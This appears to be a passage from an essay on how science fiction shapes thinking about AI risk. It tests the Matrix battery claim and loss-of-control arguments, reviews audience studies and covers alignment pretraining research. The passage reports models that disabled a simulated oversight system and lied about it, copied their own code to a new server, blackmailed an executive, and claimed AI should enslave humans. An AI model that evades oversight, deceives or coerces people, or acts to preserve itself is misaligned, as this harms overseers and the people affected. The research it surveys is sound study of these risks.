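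Turing drew on *Erewhon* when he predicted that machines would take control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on preparing for such emergencies, notes in a footnote that the machines in the novel never take control.

*Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) defends fiction more broadly, arguing that it helps the public reason about strange fears. People can then dismiss the unfounded ones and discuss others that first seemed too far-fetched. The article also accepts that apocalyptic stories may damage confidence in useful AI. The battery story supports the article's defence of fiction rather well. It led people on mailing lists and physics forums to work out how much heat a body gives off, and most of them rejected the idea.

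The publisher of *AI narratives*, an essay collection edited by Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and Sarah Dillon, likewise calls stories a "crucial epistemic site" for debates about AI, meaning a place where people work out what they know. The essays cover subjects like slavery and dehumanisation, where the open questions are often moral rather than technical. A calculation in watts can show that the power plant in *The Matrix* is useless, but not whether it wrongs a sleeper who is happy in the simulation. The science-fiction writer Chen Qiufan, whom the 2024 article quotes, values the genre partly because it can "spark empathy".

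Technical definitions also direct moral attention, sometimes away from victims. *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter by critics from the humanities, objects that Bostrom's definition of existential risk sets too high a threshold. The definition covers only events that would end Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential, so a disaster that caused suffering across the planet but left humanity able to recover would fall into a lesser category. *Metropolis* draws its audience's concern to workers whose injuries don't threaten anyone's extinction, which is a good reason to watch the film whether or not it shows a likely future.

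### Five tests

Five questions help to separate a speculative picture from a risk analysis:

1. Does the claim name a mechanism, so that a reader can follow each step from cause to result?
2. Does it give quantities, with units?
3. Does it rule out cheaper means to the same end?
4. Would some observation count against it?
5. Does it survive when the plot no longer needs human heroes?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a section on loss of control that is a useful comparison for the battery claim. A large group of researchers led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published the report in February 2026. It defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. For that to happen, systems would need the ability to undermine control, a tendency to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the opportunity.

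| Test | Human batteries | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | Yes, but it conflicts with conservation of energy | Partly: conditions and causes, without a full route to catastrophe |
| Quantities | Yes, but incomplete | Few, and no probability |
| Cheaper means | Fails: the machines have fusion | Largely unexamined |
| Observation against it | Yes, and measurements of body heat count against it | Yes for many parts, unclear for the whole |
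| No heroes needed | Fails | Passes |

The battery claim is false, but it is easier to test than one might expect. Morpheus names a process and a number of BTUs, which made it possible to calculate a sleeper's heat.

Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a system might acquire a goal its developers didn't intend. Developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but didn't make the answers more accurate. A system may also learn the wrong lesson from good examples. Researchers trained a game-playing agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place.

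Laboratory tests give examples of what a system with such a goal might do. Some models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight system and later made false statements about it. In at least one study, a model copied to a new server what the researchers had presented as its own code. These tests don't show how such behaviour would lead to the worst outcomes that Bengio's group mentions, including human extinction. Instrumental goals are one possible explanation, but the group lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence.

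The section contains few numbers. The main one is the doubling time for the length of tasks AI agents can complete alone, which had been about seven months since 2019. The section doesn't specify what task length would allow an AI to escape control, so a reader can't use the trend to estimate when that might happen. It also doesn't quantify "extremely costly".

An AI might have easier options than escaping control, such as asking for permission, paying for what it needs, or doing as much of the task as the rules allow. Bengio's group mentions resistance to shutdown, but doesn't compare what a system would gain by it with what it could get by cooperating. The comparison matters because models preferred ethical ways to reach their goals when they had any, according to Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, the study in which models blackmailed an executive.

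The fourth test gives the most mixed result. In February 2026, Bengio's group reported that agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Other researchers can repeat such tests, and the results may change quickly. If the length of the tasks agents can complete doubled every seven months, it would more than double between February and October. If it stopped growing for several years, concern about loss of control should fall.

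Bengio's group also reports that leading models now often recognise when they are being tested, which makes it harder to count good behaviour as evidence of safety. This is a reasonable worry, but if bad behaviour always raises the estimated risk and good behaviour never lowers it, the claim can become impossible to refute. Researchers can avoid this by deciding before a test which result would reassure them. The group admits that it is still difficult to say when a model would be dangerous enough to require mandatory safeguards.

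The plot of *The Matrix* depends on its heroes, so the film needs living captives, a simulation for them to see through and a way out of the pods. People could lose control of intelligent machines without any of these. It is quite possible that they would not notice what was happening or would have no way to respond, though this would make a poor plot.

Good-story bias could still affect which scenarios the researchers chose. Their section covers active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. In a footnote, they exclude passive loss of control, in which people gradually let AI make so many decisions that they can no longer take charge, and point to similar scenarios elsewhere in the report. Passive loss of control would be easy to underrate because it has no villain and no moment of escape.

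Researchers also disagree about what they are forecasting. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common, clear definition of loss of control in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described it as leaving "no clear path to regaining control", while the 2026 edition says that regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Some experts consulted for both editions thought loss of control implausible, while others took the possibility of extinction seriously. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* adopts the 2026 definition but notes that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction.

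### What stories do to their audiences

*Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (Cave and Dihal, 2019) surveys 300 works of fiction and non-fiction and sorts the hopes and fears it finds into four pairs. People hope that AI will let them live much longer, but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work, but fear becoming unnecessary. They hope that machines will satisfy their desires, but fear that people will then stop needing one another. They hope that AI will give them power over others, but fear that it will turn on them.

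Cave and Dihal argue that each pair of hope and fear depends on control, and that hope becomes fear as people lose it. *The Matrix* belongs mainly to the last pair. *Manna*, in which the program first directs workers and then replaces them, belongs mainly to the second. The survey shows which ideas recur but doesn't measure how they affect readers.

Experts often assume that popular stories about AI have a bad effect. In the interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, many objected that these stories polarise opinion and hide what the technology can do now. Some worried that stories about superintelligence distract from current problems. One interviewee from the arts and humanities said that books by Bostrom and Tegmark contain vivid stories, which make a danger easy to talk about but do not make it the greatest danger.

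In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about human extinction make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly in the United States. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. Others saw five about present harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in one newspaper's style so that stylistic differences would not affect the results.

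The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such a disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the first experiment, ratings of AI's ability to cause those harms rose by 0.18 points. In the second, participants rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance after correction for the many hypotheses tested. There was no such fall in the third and largest experiment, and people in every group of that experiment thought present harms were more likely than extinction.

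This is good evidence that a few headlines don't push other worries out of people's minds. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of films and news coverage, and it can't show whether a minister or a research funder with a fixed budget neglects one problem to deal with another. Critics who complain about distraction are often thinking of ministers and funders.

Extinction stories may also do little to make the public act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that people worry more about AI when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to connect extinction with their own lives. Both studies could be right, since a story about extinction can fail both to distract people from present harms and to make them act on the risk.

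### The charge that extinction is science fiction

When Hoes announced her results on social media, she called the threat of extinction "sci-fi doom". A blogger who welcomed the findings in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* described the label as "totally inappropriate". The label could mean only that the idea appears in novels, which is true but irrelevant, because atomic bombs appeared in novels too. It could also mean that the idea has no better support than a novel provides, and a critic who claims that has to look at the evidence.

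In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He is replying to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that dismissed "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" and called for attention to actual risks instead, and to a *Washington Post* article that described extinction from AI as "a purely hypothetical risk".

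Price's example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk nearer one in 100. Price suggests the accident rate of airliners, roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten everyone. By that standard, someone who thinks AI is unlikely to cause human extinction would still have to be extraordinarily confident of this before refusing to discuss it.

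Anyone can demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price answers that expert opinion has to filter such claims, and that experts give an AI disaster a probability far from tiny. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of an outcome such as human extinction. But people who build AI have no special training in forecasting, and films may have influenced their estimates as much as anyone else's. Their concern is a good reason to examine the argument, but a weaker reason to accept a particular number.

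### Stories as training data

A story about an intelligent machine might help cause the behaviour it describes, even though it is not evidence of what a machine will do. Language models learn from large amounts of text, including novels, film plots and essays about dangerous AI. A model acting as an AI assistant may draw on those texts to predict how an AI behaves. In 2025 Alexander Turner, who had earlier worked on the theorems about power, called this possibility "self-fulfilling misalignment". *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a forum post, lists related essays by Beren Millidge and a writer known as nostalgebraist.

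Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the first controlled study of the idea in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), on about 550 billion tokens, or fragments of words. One model had the ordinary mix of web text. For another, a filter flagged about 9% of the main training data and removed most texts about AI. Two more models had the ordinary mix plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either badly or well. The documents included research papers, news stories and science fiction passages.

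The team then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions, one of which went against its developers' intentions. In one scenario, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers or to itself. The artificial documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of the scenarios. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
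|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Texts about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra texts about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra texts about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering out discussion of AI helped, and adding good examples helped much more. The extra bad examples had a small effect on familiar situations and none on new ones. The small effect, a rise from 45% to 51%, is hard to interpret because a model that chose at random would score 50%. It might reflect a slight preference for misbehaviour or just a weaker preference for behaving well.

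Tice and colleagues gave all four models further training to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Surprisingly, the model with extra bad examples then chose badly less often than the ordinary one. They suggest that a model with a clearer idea of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. When they added the bad examples only near the end of the original training, the harm lasted through the further training. The model that had read good examples kept its advantage. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose badly 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model.

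These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and the team lacked the resources to repeat each training run to see how much the results varied by chance. The filter removed news and technical research as well as fiction, so the study can't show that novels and films were responsible.

Anthropic has made the boldest claim about fiction's influence on AI. The May 2026 Ars Technica article *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* quotes the company as tracing its models' blackmail mainly to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". In the technical account, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) write more cautiously that the model "most likely learned" its expectations about AI from science fiction. They also blame Anthropic's safety training, which was mostly ordinary chat, with almost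 no practice using the tools that models used in the blackmail test.

They think the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and reverted to what it had learned about how AIs behave in such stories. This explanation fits one of their tests, a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, in which a version of Claude misbehaved more often when the AI in the prompt had a name other than Claude. Safety training had taught the model how Claude behaves, but apparently had less influence on how it played other AIs.

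The team then trained models on new stories about AIs that behaved well. The stories were not written to resemble the tests, but about 14 million tokens of them significantly reduced misbehaviour. A larger collection, which combined stories with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

That is a large effect, but a remedy doesn't prove a cause, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model without stories, using just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. Its average rate of misbehaviour across three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. If training on good advice works that well, the original problem may have been a lack of ethical training rather than too many stories about evil robots.

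The general-reader version of Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, but that the company's checks still can't rule out catastrophic actions by a model. A good score is limited evidence of how a model will behave elsewhere. After training on scenarios like those in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar scenarios.

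Blackmail emails do the same harm even if the models that wrote them were only continuing a familiar story, as The Next Web (2026) suggests.

Models can also start to talk like film villains after further training on data that contains no stories. Quanta Magazine (2025) reports an experiment in which Jan Betley and his colleagues at Truthful AI, a non-profit, trained existing models to write computer code with security flaws. One of these models then said that AI should enslave humans. Training on the flawed code evidently triggered this statement, but the model may have learned the idea from stories in its original training data. A better test of fiction's influence would be to train two otherwise identical models, removing only the stories about AI from one model's training data and keeping the news and research in both.
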